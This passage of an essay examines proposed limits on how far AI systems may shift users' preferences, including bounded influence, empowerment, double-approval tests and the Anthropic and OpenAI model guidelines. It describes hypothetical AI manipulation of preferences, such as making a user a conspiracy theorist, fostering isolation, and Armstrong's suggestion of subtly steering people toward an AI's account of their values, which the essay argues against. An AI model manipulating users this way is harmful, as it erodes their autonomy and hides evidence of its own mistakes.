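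*Bounded influence* applies to changes of every kind. It compares the person's average expected preferences under the AI's policy with those she would have under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. The distance between the two cannot exceed a maximum at any step, and the sum over all steps cannot exceed a budget. Suppose Alice would give health a weight of 0.8 without the assistant, and the maximum distance is 0.2. The assistant could then lower that weight to 0.6 but no further.

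However, the formulas have some odd effects. As written, the maximum limits how far she can ever get from the baseline, however slowly she changes, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. The budget counts a lasting change again at every step. A shift of 0.1 that lasts 100 days uses up 10 units, while a shift of 0.5 that lasts 10 days uses up only 5, so a short obsession uses less of the budget than a small permanent improvement. And because the comparison is between averages, an AI could toss a coin to decide which of two opposite causes to make her fanatical about, and still leave her average preference unchanged.

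A larger problem arises if the smoker asks her AI to help her stop wanting cigarettes. With minimal intervention she would go on craving them, so if that is the baseline, most of the help she asked for counts as excessive influence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction. They also suggest that an AI tutor may be best compared with a human tutor, so the smoker's AI might be compared with a good counsellor. But a designer who compares the smoker's AI with a counsellor, and Alice's with no intervention, has already decided that losing a taste for cigarettes is an improvement and losing a concern for health is not.

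The smoker's request suggests another way to tell the two apart. She approves of the change beforehand and will probably approve of it afterwards, whereas Alice approves only afterwards. An AI could require both:

| Change | Approval before | Approval after | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smoker loses her craving | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist | No | Yes | No |
| Derek becomes a poet | Yes | No | No |
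| Charlie gives up unhealthy ways of thinking | No | Yes | No |
| Huck loses his sympathy for Jim | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three verdicts look reasonable, though Derek might object that he never asked to be happy. Charlie, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of thinking in ways that harm him. The double test would stop the chatbot from changing his mind, although he might later be grateful. The test would allow Huck Finn's feelings to be changed, because he already wished he felt less for Jim and would presumably have been pleased afterwards. An AI that respected his judgment both before and after the change would have helped him hand Jim over.

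Bob and Charlie have the same pattern of approval, so their preferences before and after the change don't explain why most people would treat them differently. To explain that, one has to know how each change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about people whose moral judgments change over time. It distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires understanding the mechanism behind the change. The difference is easy to state if Charlie came to see that he had been blaming himself for things he couldn't control and Bob came to believe a forgery, but it is harder to state for the altruist who reads the novel.

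The last limit, *empowerment*, requires the AI to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. Kanwal and Tran count her ability to form new beliefs and preferences as one of those options. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the danger of an AI delegate that pursues a person's stated objective while gradually making her less able to revise it. For example, Alice's assistant might choose and order her meals so smoothly that after two years she no longer knows how to cook.

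This limit has an advantage over endorsement, because someone can check whether Alice can still cook without relying on whether she is pleased. But people can keep an option and lose all wish to use it. Bob always has the option of going back, since he would return to his old self if the AI stopped showing him theories, but as a conspiracy theorist he never wants it to stop.

### Who sets the tolerances?

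Kanwal and Tran don't specify the size of any tolerance, the baseline, the measures of distance or how to divide preferences into layers. They call these "modeling decisions" and want designers to make them openly so that other people can dispute them. That is better than hiding them, but a company that earns more when people spend longer with its product has a reason to choose large tolerances. Carroll and colleagues expect this kind of commercial pressure to often work against users' well-being.

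The user could set the tolerances herself, making the limits her own metapreferences, but the AI could then influence those too. Someone who begins with an influence budget of 1 may, after a year of agreeable conversation with the AI, see no harm in raising it to 5. She could instead fix the number in advance and tell the AI to ignore later requests to change it, as Alice did with fast food. But when Alice later asks for a burger, somebody still has to decide whether to follow her earlier instruction or her new request.

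### People who won't be told what they want

Some metapreferences are about the AI's account of what a person values. *Resolving human values completely and adequately* describes one that sounds harmless, the wish to agree with whatever the AI works out. Suppose a woman will eventually give privacy a weight of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, so the AI uses 0.5 for now. If she has told the AI that she wants to agree with it, the AI has a reason to steer her towards 0.5. Armstrong notes that she may find this dubious.

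The opposite metapreference, the dislike of being told what one wants, is probably more common. In his 2019 agenda, Armstrong expects a person's other preferences to stop an AI from forcibly rewriting her until she agrees. He also mentions a gentler remedy, in which the AI offers a first version of what she wants and refines it with her, so that the result is partly her own work.

Armstrong also suggests that if we were confident the account was fairly safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate her preferences towards it. When a reader asked why, he answered that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that someone who is told her true preferences is likely to insist that they are slightly different. The manipulation would compensate for this rebellious impulse.

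Another reader objected that the AI could simply let people change their minds, since they might learn over time that being capricious with it doesn't serve them well. If they found out it was manipulating them, they would trust it less and want to rebel even more.

The objection seems right, and it would have force even if nobody ever found out. When a woman says that the AI has misunderstood her, she may be right, or she may be reacting to being told. Her protest is one of the few signs that could reveal a mistake. An AI that quietly talked her out of it would lose that evidence, and her new agreement would look like proof that its account of her was correct. The AI's confidence beforehand is little help, since it comes from the same process she is disputing.

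An AI could openly separate the two possibilities by showing her several accounts of what she wants, without saying which one it favours, and asking her which fits best. If she picks the favoured one and rejects it only when she learns where it came from, she was objecting to its source. If she picks another, the AI has some evidence that its favoured account is wrong.

### What AI companies tell their models

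Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and relatives in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of a person's preferences should count. Some AI companies now rely on similar judgment and describe in ordinary language how their models should treat users.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it to train its AI model, Claude. As of June 2026, the document applied a reflective test to one kind of influence, people's reliance on the model: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a user may want some code without wanting to learn how to write it. But if she has said that she wants to get better at programming, Claude should treat her reliance differently. Her remark works as a metapreference about how much to depend on the model, and it can override what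 she seems to want from a particular request.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a counterpart called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI summarized an earlier version, it said that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. That wording protects the user's process of deciding, whereas Anthropic's sentence about reliance depends on the judgment a user would reach.

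On its own, Anthropic's sentence would have the same weakness as Kanwal and Tran's limit. A lonely man who has talked to Claude every evening for a year may have come to prefer it to his friends, and he may wholeheartedly endorse that preference on reflection. But the constitution also tells Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing, while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude may draw on what people have generally learned about being a good presence in someone's life, to avoid imposing its own idea of what is good for them. The constitution counts flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralizing as disrespectful. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to.

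These standards could protect the lonely man even after his metapreferences had changed, because they don't depend on his approval. They come from Anthropic's view of what people have learned about friendship, which he might disagree with. His endorsement of relying on an AI deserves some suspicion, since it grew out of that reliance. A man who moved to a remote island to get away from people, years before he had an AI to talk to, has a better claim to be left alone. Claude would need to know something about their histories to tell the two men apart.
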